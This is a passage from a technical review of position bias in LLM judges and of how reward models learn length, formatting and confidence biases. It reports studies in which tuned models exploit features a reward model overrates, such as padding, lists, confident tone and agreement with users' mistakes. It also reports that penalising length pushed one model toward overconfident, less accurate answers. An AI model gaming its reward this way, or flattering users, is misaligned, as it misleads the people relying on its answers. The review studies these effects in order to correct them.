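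The proof that order no longer matters goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order of the answers, neither do the scores computed from them, the positions PINE assigns from those scores, or the layer's output. This applies to each layer in turn, so the verdict is the same in both orders.

The paper tested PINE on RewardBench, where each pair of answers includes a known better one. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the better answer first, with it second, and under PINE. For the reasoning questions, it also gives accuracy when the order was random.

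| Judge | All questions: first / second | All questions: PINE | Reasoning: first / second | Reasoning: random order | Reasoning: PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5 / 66.3 | 66.7 | 80.3 / 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0 / 76.5 | 77.4 | 87.8 / 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 36.3 / 66.2 | 52.9 | 43.3 / 57.2 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 29.5 / 76.6 | 58.2 | 42.8 / 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
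| Qwen1.5-7B | 61.4 / 59.6 | 61.5 | 62.1 / 54.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 74.2 / 74.8 | 74.8 | 78.3 / 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 79.6 / 69.5 | 71.8 | 83.0 / 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 87.2 / 75.7 | 82.9 | 90.0 / 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 / 80.5 | 84.5 | 93.7 / 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE's verdicts provably don't depend on the order of the answers, so the experiments could not have come out otherwise. As with averaging over both orders, this success doesn't show where a bias came from. If a judge had learned to prefer the first answer because the first was always better in its training pairs, PINE would remove that bias too, because the judge could no longer tell which answer came first. The proof confirms that order enters only through the mask and the position encoding, but it doesn't explain why a judge uses that information to favour one side.

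The proof doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, so the gains in the table are an empirical finding, but their size is uncertain. The judges ran at temperature 0, so accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. For Llama-3-8B on the reasoning questions, that average is about 73, but the reported random-order accuracy is 65.3, which is lower than in either fixed order. Measured against these averages, PINE raises Llama-3-8B's accuracy by less than half a point instead of 8.1 and Llama-3-70B's by 3.6 points instead of 8.7, and it lowers Qwen1.5-72B's by almost 7.

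Even where accuracy rises, removing the position bias may not be the reason. The paper also tested a method that blocks attention between the answers and gives both the same positions. This also makes the output independent of order, but it scored 56.5% with Llama-3-8B and 53.4% with Qwen1.5-7B on the reasoning questions, compared with 73.4% and 63.0% for PINE. The main difference is that PINE lets each answer attend to the other, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

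### Blocking attention between the answers

A more informative test in the same paper blocks attention between the answers but leaves their positions unchanged. The first answer's tokens could never attend to the second answer, so the block only stops the second answer's tokens from attending to the first. The closing tokens can still attend to both. Order can still affect the verdict, so this experiment could show whether the blocked attention had shifted verdicts toward the first answer or the second.

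The paper's hypothesis is that the causal mask favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text, in line with most of the theories of influence. Blocking attention between the answers removes much of the advantage the mask gives the first answer, so the hypothesis predicts that the judge's preference will shift towards the second. The paper also reports a similar earlier shift in Llama-3-8B when attention between 20 documents was blocked.

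The shares in the last column follow from the accuracies. If a judge always picks one of the two answers, and is right a% of the time when the better answer is first and b% when it is second, it picks the first answer in (50 + (a − b)/2)% of cases.

| Judge, reasoning questions | Attention between answers | Better answer first / second | Share choosing first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | normal | 80.3 / 66.0 | 57.2% |
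| Llama-3-8B | blocked | 43.7 / 66.7 | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | normal | 62.1 / 54.3 | 53.9% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | blocked | 60.7 / 44.1 | 58.3% |

As predicted, Llama-3-8B goes from favouring the first answer to favouring the second, and nearly all of the change comes from pairs in which the better answer is first. Qwen1.5-7B instead favours the first answer more strongly, and it loses accuracy mainly on pairs in which the better answer is second. The models also split this way across all questions, where the gap between the two orders goes from +1.2 to −9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and from +1.8 to +9.1 for Qwen1.5-7B.

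This is causal evidence that attention between the answers affects which one a judge prefers, and evidence against a general rule that such attention helps the first answer. Perhaps the second answer's tokens encode a comparison with the first, and the two models use that comparison differently, but the experiment doesn't test this.

This result calls for caution because the comparison covers only two models, neither of which had ever processed text with such a gap in its attention. Both also became less accurate, and a judge that can no longer tell the answers apart may fall back on a default. The change in lean could partly reflect those defaults, whose origin would still need explaining.

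### Similar judges, different leans

The biggest problem for a purely architectural explanation is that models built in much the same way favor different positions. In the Qwen1.5 family, the 4B model is right on 29.5% of all RewardBench questions when the better answer is first and 76.6% when it is second, so it picks the second answer almost three times in four. The 110B model favors the first answer, scoring 87.2% and 75.7% in the same two cases, and the 32B model has almost no preference for either position.

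Architectural theories predict that extra layers strengthen primacy, and larger models usually have more layers, but in the later Qwen2.5 family the larger model showed less primacy. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, asked Qwen2.5 models which of two companies was the better investment, using all ordered pairs of 18 large US firms. For the 1.5B model, being named first typically raised a company's probability of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. For the 14B model, the shift was within 8 points of zero on nine of the ten criteria. However, picking stocks by their ticker symbols is a fairly different task from judging answers.

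The same study found that the wording of the prompt had a large effect. When asked about growth prospects under the default prompt, the 14B model typically favoured neither the first nor the second company named. With a system prompt to act as a conservative investment advisor, it shifted by about 49 points towards the second. The model's weights, mask and position encoding were the same in both cases.

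More recent judges also differ widely. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated the lean of three judges comparing summaries of news articles. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

- 2θ + 2β when A comes first
- 2θ − 2β when A comes second

where θ is how much better A seems to the judge and β is the judge's lean towards the first slot. Subtracting one line from the other and dividing by 4 gives β. For two equally good answers, a negative β means that the odds favour the second slot by e^(−2β) to 1.

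| Judge | β | Odds for the second slot, equal answers | Chose second slot in both orders | Chose first slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 | 68 pairs | 38 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 | 273 pairs | 27 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 | 794 pairs | 1 pair |

All three lean towards the second answer, though DeepSeek's estimate is compatible with zero, so they differ in the strength of that preference, not its direction. Two of the three developers don't publish their architectures, so this comparison is less clean than the one within Qwen1.5.

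Other measurements of the same models differ from these results. Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost always chose the second summary when order decided the verdict, had only a small net lean on the MT-Bench answers in the 2026 audit. GPT-4o-mini's lean seems to reverse in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where most of its verdicts favored the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small and the studies used different prompts, but a fixed property of the model would not produce such a reversal.

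Older results conflict in the same way. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes ChatGPT as preferring the second position, but Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in 1.2%. Across 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), in which models chose between two texts, the share of first-position choices ranged from 11% for GPT-3.5 to 92% for Llama 3.1 70B. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day gave 11% and 49%, so some reported position preferences may not be stable even for one judge on one task.

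Judges still tend somewhat to favour the first answer. Across the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. A causal mask that gave early text an advantage would produce this pattern, but so would training data that tended to put the better option first. The lean also varied by criterion and language. On a scale where 0 means no lean, it averaged 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. It was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and less than half that in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

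### Attention patterns and choices can come apart

Attention seems to explain much of how position affects retrieval. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) had models look up a value in a long list of keys and values. When the right entry was near the start or end of the prompt, it got more attention in the layers involved in retrieval, and the models were more accurate.

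Models' choices don't closely follow their attention. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from sets of up to 160 candidates, with the right one equally likely to be in any position. They favored early candidates, and more strongly in larger sets, even though their attention patterns differed substantially. If attention weights directly determined the choice, the models' preferences should have varied more.

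Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested the same models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, on both retrieval and multiple-choice questions. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, most showed the familiar U-shape. On multiple-choice questions, the first option generally had an advantage over all the others. A U-shape in retrieval is therefore a poor guide to which option a model will favour on a multiple-choice question, and probably to which answer it will favour as a judge.

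### Preferring a place or preferring a label

The usual judge prompt labels the first answer "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. The PINE results have the same ambiguity, because the better answer was labeled A whenever it came first.

Reversing the labels while keeping the answers in place would separate the judge's lean towards the first position (p) from its lean towards the label A (l). If the two effects add, the total lean towards the first answer is p + l with the ordinary labels and p − l with the labels reversed. Half the sum of these two measurements is then p, and half their difference is l.

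Zheng and colleagues ran a looser version of this test, replacing the assistants' names instead of swapping them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge favoured the first slot and the second slot.

| Judge | Original names: first / second | New names: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0 / 1.2 | 38.8 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 30.0 / 5.0 | 28.7 / 5.0 |

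With the new names, Claude-v1 stopped favouring the first answer and somewhat favoured the second. GPT-3.5 was responding partly to the label, and GPT-4 hardly at all. The new names may also have introduced biases of their own.

*Anchored Answers* (2024) studied GPT-2 models that wrongly chose option A on multiple-choice questions. It identified attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), mostly near the final layer, that pushed the models towards A. In one example, the last token of the prompt attended more to the letter A than to the letter of the correct option. Attention carries this label preference, but the heads are responding to the letter itself, which the theories of early and late influence don't cover.

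Labels don't fully explain the preference for early candidates. *Overwhelmed by Choice* reversed the candidates' numbering as a control and concluded that their order was the main cause. It is unclear whether labels or order matter more in current judges. Li and colleagues can't separate the two in their multiple-choice results either, because option A always came first.

### Close calls

Position matters most when the answers are similar in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran 15 judges on 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 evaluations. They found that the quality gap between the answers strongly affected position bias, while the length of the prompt's parts had only a weak effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside judging. The order of two economic options affected models' choices mainly when the options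 were close in value.

The weak effect of answer length counts against explanations in which attention fades with distance in tokens, because longer answers put the first answer further from the verdict. It counts less against explanations based on position as a fraction of the prompt.

A constant lean in the log-odds, as in the formula from *BayesJudge*, is enough to explain why position matters less when the quality gap is large. With GPT-4o-mini's β of −0.57, and ignoring ties, each of two equally good answers has a 24% chance of winning when it is first and 76% when it is second, a difference of 52 points. With the same β, an answer that would win 98% of the time without any lean wins about 94% of the time when first and 99% when second, a difference of about 5 points.

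The choice of test pairs therefore also strongly affects how biased a judge appears. Zheng and colleagues used similar answers, which lead to many close calls and so to many reversals. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, although a difference in quality gaps can't by itself make a judge that favours the second answer favour the first.

### How training could produce a lean

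A judge trained on unbalanced data would also learn a constant lean in the log-odds. Suppose the better answer comes first in 60% of the training pairs. When the judge can't tell two answers apart, its best guess is then the first one, with log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. On other pairs, it should add the same 0.4 to the log-odds based on content. If the better answer comes first in exactly half the training pairs, the added term is zero. The opposite imbalance would produce a lean towards the second answer in the same architecture. This account explains why leans vary and why they matter most in close calls, but nobody has shown that the pretraining or tuning data of the judges discussed here had such imbalances.

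If this explanation is right, shuffling the answers during training should help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Rubric-ARM, the system in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes a list of criteria for the request, and a second copy, the judge, compares the answers against the list. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for agreeing with the preference labels, and the answers are put in random order. The researchers measured accuracy on six benchmark sets with the answers in the original order, the reversed order and a random mixture of the two, and calculated the gap between the best and worst results.

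| Judge | Average gap between orders, in points |
|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | 1.27 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.47 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen2.5 version) | 4.58 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 6.15 |
| RRM-7B | 22.08 |

Xu and colleagues credit the shuffling with much of the stability. But they didn't train an otherwise identical judge without it, and the judges in the table differ in several ways. Rubric-RM, which also works from written criteria but had only supervised training, is close to Rubric-ARM in stability. The criteria may therefore matter more than the shuffling. A judge with explicit requirements to check, such as "exactly two paragraphs", can tell more pairs of answers apart.

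Examples in the prompt can also change a model's position bias without changing its weights. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample judgments, one win for each side and one tie, and its consistency across answer orders rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. Li and colleagues saw the opposite with Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice questions, where five worked examples increased the gap between its best and worst answer positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters in the examples may contribute to effects like this.

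Comparing a base model, fresh from pretraining, with its tuned version as pairwise judges would show more directly what tuning does. None of the studies discussed here does this, although such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The closest is *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which had three versions of Qwen3-8B classify texts on ordered scales, such as very negative to very positive. The base version changed its answers 20 to 26 percentage points more often than the instruction-tuned version when the worked examples moved to a different part of the prompt. Reversing the numbering of the scale affected both versions about equally. Since the effect of tuning depended so much on what was reordered, it's hard to guess from these results how tuning affects a judge's sensitivity to the order of two answers.

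### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes an analysis first can review both answers before choosing one. The broadest evidence that reasoning reduces order effects comes from Li and colleagues. On English multiple-choice questions without worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models in "thinking" mode, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were almost unaffected by position. But with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the gap could still be large in other languages, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

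These tasks have a right answer that the model can often work out without comparing the options. A judge choosing between two decent travel blog posts has no such answer to work out, so the benefit may not apply there.

Results from actual judges are mixed on how written reasoning affects position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much a judge's scores for a pair of answers changed when their order was swapped. Leaving out the written reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so the judges without reasoning had fewer extreme cases. A plausible reason is that a written analysis ends in a firm conclusion, so if the order changes the analysis, the verdict flips completely instead of shifting a little. When judges ranked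 a whole list of answers, however, the method with an intermediate reasoning step had the least position bias.

RRM-7B, which had the largest gap in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, is itself a reasoning judge. Its accuracy on one set of instruction-following questions was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them in the other.

### Looking for the responsible attention heads

Switching off individual attention heads while a judge compares two answers in both orders would be a more precise test than blocking all attention between the answers. If a head causes position bias, removing it should make the judge favour one position less and leave its preference between the answers largely unchanged. Removing a head that only helps the judge read the answers would affect both the position bias and that preference.

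Two studies used methods that could be used to test this. Dimino and colleagues zeroed each attention head of their Qwen2.5 models in turn and recorded how the difference between the two companies' scores changed. They trace the position bias to particular layers and heads. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) copied the activity of attention heads from one prompt to another and disabled the most influential ones, partly in a task where the model compared two documents. It examined how an assigned role affects the ranking, and the heads it found had only small effects. Neither study examined the order of answers in a judge's prompt, and no other work discussed here has done so at the level of single heads.

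## Do human labels teach reward models to favour length and style?

The usual explanation for a judge's preference for long or heavily formatted answers is that it comes from people. This inheritance explanation has four premises:

1. Human raters favour longer or more polished answers by more than the content justifies.
2. Reward models trained on the raters' choices learn this preference, and may exaggerate it.
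3. RLHF passes the preference from the reward model to the chat model.
4. The chat model applies the preference when it judges other models' answers.

A model that has learned to write long answers does not necessarily rate them highly, so the last premise needs evidence from judges. Researchers can test the other premises on preference data, reward models and tuned chat models.

### How much longer the preferred answers are

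*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, measures how often the preferred answer in a pair is the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for a test set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

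| Preference data | Source of the labels | Length gap |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | human raters | longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs |
| Anthropic dialogues | human raters | longer answer preferred in 58% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | upvotes | longer answer preferred in 59.6% |
| RLCD (dialogues) | automatic | longer answer preferred in 63.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | users | 192 words against 160 |
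| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words against 175 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words against 239 |

Preferred answers are longer in every dataset, but the gaps are modest where paid raters labelled the data. Always picking the longer answer would match 56 to 58% of their choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The largest gaps are in data without human labels. In RLCD, a model wrote the "rejected" answers after being told, for example, to be unhelpful, and in AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judged the answers.

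Formatting shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that both Arena users and GPT-4 favoured answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the users did not, so those two preferences are hard to attribute to raters like these.

None of these figures separates the effect of length or formatting from that of content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It followed the double-rewriting procedure of *RATE*, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning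 the human vote was −0.12, meaning people slightly preferred the version with less of it.

Lists were the exception, since people preferred the structured versions most of the time, about as often as the reward models did. So there is good evidence that raters like lists for their own sake, but much less evidence that they like length that adds no content.

Length can still mislead people. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's explanations and stated how confident they were in its answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters who can't check an answer could easily make the same mistake, although these experiments didn't test how people choose between answers.

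### How a reward model learns from the labels

Reward models usually train on the Bradley-Terry loss. For each pair of answers, it is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that σ(r_w − r_l) is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and let g be the reward gap in favour of the longer one. The 60% of labels that favour the longer answer push g up with strength 1 − σ(g), and the other 40% push it down with strength σ(g). The two balance when 0.6(1 − σ(g)) = 0.4σ(g), which gives σ(g) = 0.6 and g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly therefore reproduces the raters' 60% preference for the longer answer.

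But a reward model can learn the same gap from unbiased raters. Suppose raters care only about content, and the longer answer has better content in 60% of pairs. A reward model that can detect length but not content quality would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher. It would then give the same bonus to answers that are longer only because of padding.

Singhal and colleagues found signs of this kind of shortcut when they tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, the longer answer was labelled better. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same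 question was 0.72.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a gap between people and reward models. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The people who judged these pairs had not labelled the reward model's training data, so part of the gap may come from differences between raters. In a sample of that training data, when only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

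How often a kind of answer wins doesn't fully determine its average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It proves that, if the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' preferences, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement. The same algebra applies to long and short answers, so a few pairs in which raters strongly reject the long answer can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Say the long answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09.

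### Changing the labels and retraining

Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set based on UltraFeedback and trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was always labelled better. The table shows how often the retrained models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind.

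| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.14% that moved the list preference by 20 points amounts to at most about 100 pairs. These pairs give a much cleaner signal than ordinary labels, because the two responses differ only in format and the same format always wins. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format bias from very little consistent evidence, but it doesn't measure how much bias ordinary labels instil.

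In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data that included pairs with bold text or lists. It preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. When they deleted all pairs containing either format and retrained, the figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. The deletion removed 57% of the data and made the model less accurate in general, but a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why both preferences fell so close to 50%. This is strong causal evidence that labels instil format bias. However, the UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show that reward models inherit the bias from people.

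Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by length, discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at each difference in length. They then retrained the reward models on the remaining pairs.

| Data | Length–reward correlation: original / balanced | Accuracy: original / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 / −0.13 | 61.5% / 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 / −0.09 | 70% / 61.9% |
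| RLCD | 0.67 / 0.62 | 80% / 73.1% |

Balancing removed the length bias on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, so the imbalance in the labels was probably its main cause there. Of the three datasets, only WebGPT has labels from human raters. Its balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, almost all of the bias remained. Length may be correlated there with another feature that balancing doesn't remove, such as whether an answer engages with the request.

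Singhal and colleagues had more success with a remedy that doesn't target length. They added pairs that label an answer to the right question as better than a good answer to a different question, even if raters had rejected the first answer in its original pair. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Relevance is probably another feature that a reward model can learn easily, so it relies less on length.

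Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on new pairs of answers in which they had added an unwanted feature to the rejected answer. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with a drop of 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. This shows that new labels can weaken a bias, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias came from.

### What current reward models reward

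Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. Each test paired an incorrect answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model with no length bias would pick the correct answer equally often whether it was concise or padded.

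The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose concise correct answers at chance rates but usually chose padded correct ones. Several newer models favoured concision instead, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar reversal in judges, the newest generation of which penalises padding.

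A reward model can penalise padding and still generally give longer answers higher scores. On a broad benchmark, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, and 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Some of that correlation may arise because longer answers contain more content.

The effect of length also depends on how long the answer already is. Zhao and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to the scores of reward models trained on the Anthropic dialogues. Reward rose steeply with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would therefore undercorrect short answers and overcorrect long ones.

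Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all of them favoured assertive answers. Every model scored a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Human labels are a plausible source of this bias, since *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that uncertain wording strongly lowers people's confidence in an answer. But neither study traces the bias to particular labels.

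### Biases from the pretrained model

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has already learned a great deal before it is trained on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this matters by having ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

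Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start of training and then narrowed. With 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Training on about 100,000 pairs from another collection removed most of the difference, but models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

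Since the labels were the same, the remaining difference must come from the starting model. But these experiments measured values in one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about length or formatting. Singhal and colleagues' balancing experiment suggests that length bias comes from the labels instead. They built all three of their reward models on Llama-7B, and two lost their length bias once the labels were balanced, so Llama-7B can't have imposed a general preference for length.

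The starting model may matter more for agreement with users. Fein and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models trained with the same pipeline on different base models. On questions the models otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion from the user swayed the Qwen-based model 24% of the time and the Llama-based one 31% of the time. They also found that rewards correlate weakly with how typical a text is of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. They could come from the base model or from the many machine-written answers in preference data.

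### How tuning amplifies a small gap

RLHF usually maximises reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible tuned model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

In the example of two equally good answers, the longer one has a reward advantage of ln 1.5. Tuning multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(ln 1.5/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the tuned model writes the longer one 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time. With β = 1, the tuned model would match the raters' 60%.

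The starting model's habits also affect the tuned model's answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses a case that corresponds to β = 1, where the tuned probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities times the raters' preferences. If the starting model writes the longer answer only 1% of the time, the tuned model writes it about 1.5% of the time. In the extreme form, which the paper calls "preference collapse", the starting model's choice completely overrides the raters' preferences. The paper reports this collapse in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

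Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for how much tuning changes the share of answers with some feature:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share before tuning, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for answers with and without the feature, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example, p is 0.5 and m₁/m₀ is 58, which gives the rise of 48 points. Because of the factor p(1 − p), tuning hardly changes the share when almost all or almost none of the model's answers already have the feature. Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether the share rises or falls.

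The example exaggerates what happens in practice. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04, at which the same reward gap would multiply the odds by about 25,000, but real training stops well short of that. Tuning also amplifies differences in content. If raters would pick a short answer over a long one 80% of the time, a β of 0.1 multiplies the short answer's odds by 4^10, or about a million. A small length bonus therefore decides the outcome mainly when the answers are otherwise close.

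Experiments support the direction of the effect. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt from a chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

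Singhal and colleagues tuned Llama-7B models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average output length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared only outputs of similar length, 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. LLM annotators preferred the resulting models to the untuned ones in 56% of cases on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD, almost the same as with the learned rewards (58%, 58% and 63%). The annotators' own preference for length, if they had one, can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight untuned outputs gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 48% and 52% of the time.

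In at least one case, changing the labels also changed the tuned model's output. Tuning with a reward model trained on the balanced Stack Exchange data shortened output to 148 tokens, less than before tuning, and annotators preferred it to the standard tuned model's output 57% of the time. On RLCD, where balancing had failed to remove the reward model's length bias, tuning still made output longer.

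The tuning method also affects how much of a reward model's bias a chat model picks up. Zhang and colleagues tuned chat models using a reward model with an added bias towards bold text and lists. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO increased the use of both formats when the reward model labelled one fixed set of the chat model's answers, and the increase was larger when the chat model kept producing new answers to be labelled. PPO, which also has the chat model produce new answers during training, led to a larger increase than DPO on a fixed set. A model that keeps generating answers has more chances to find whatever the reward model overrates.

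### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model overrates several features, a language model trained against it can still exploit the others when one is penalised. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the newer Skywork reward models and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

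| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and any change in sycophancy was within the noise. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

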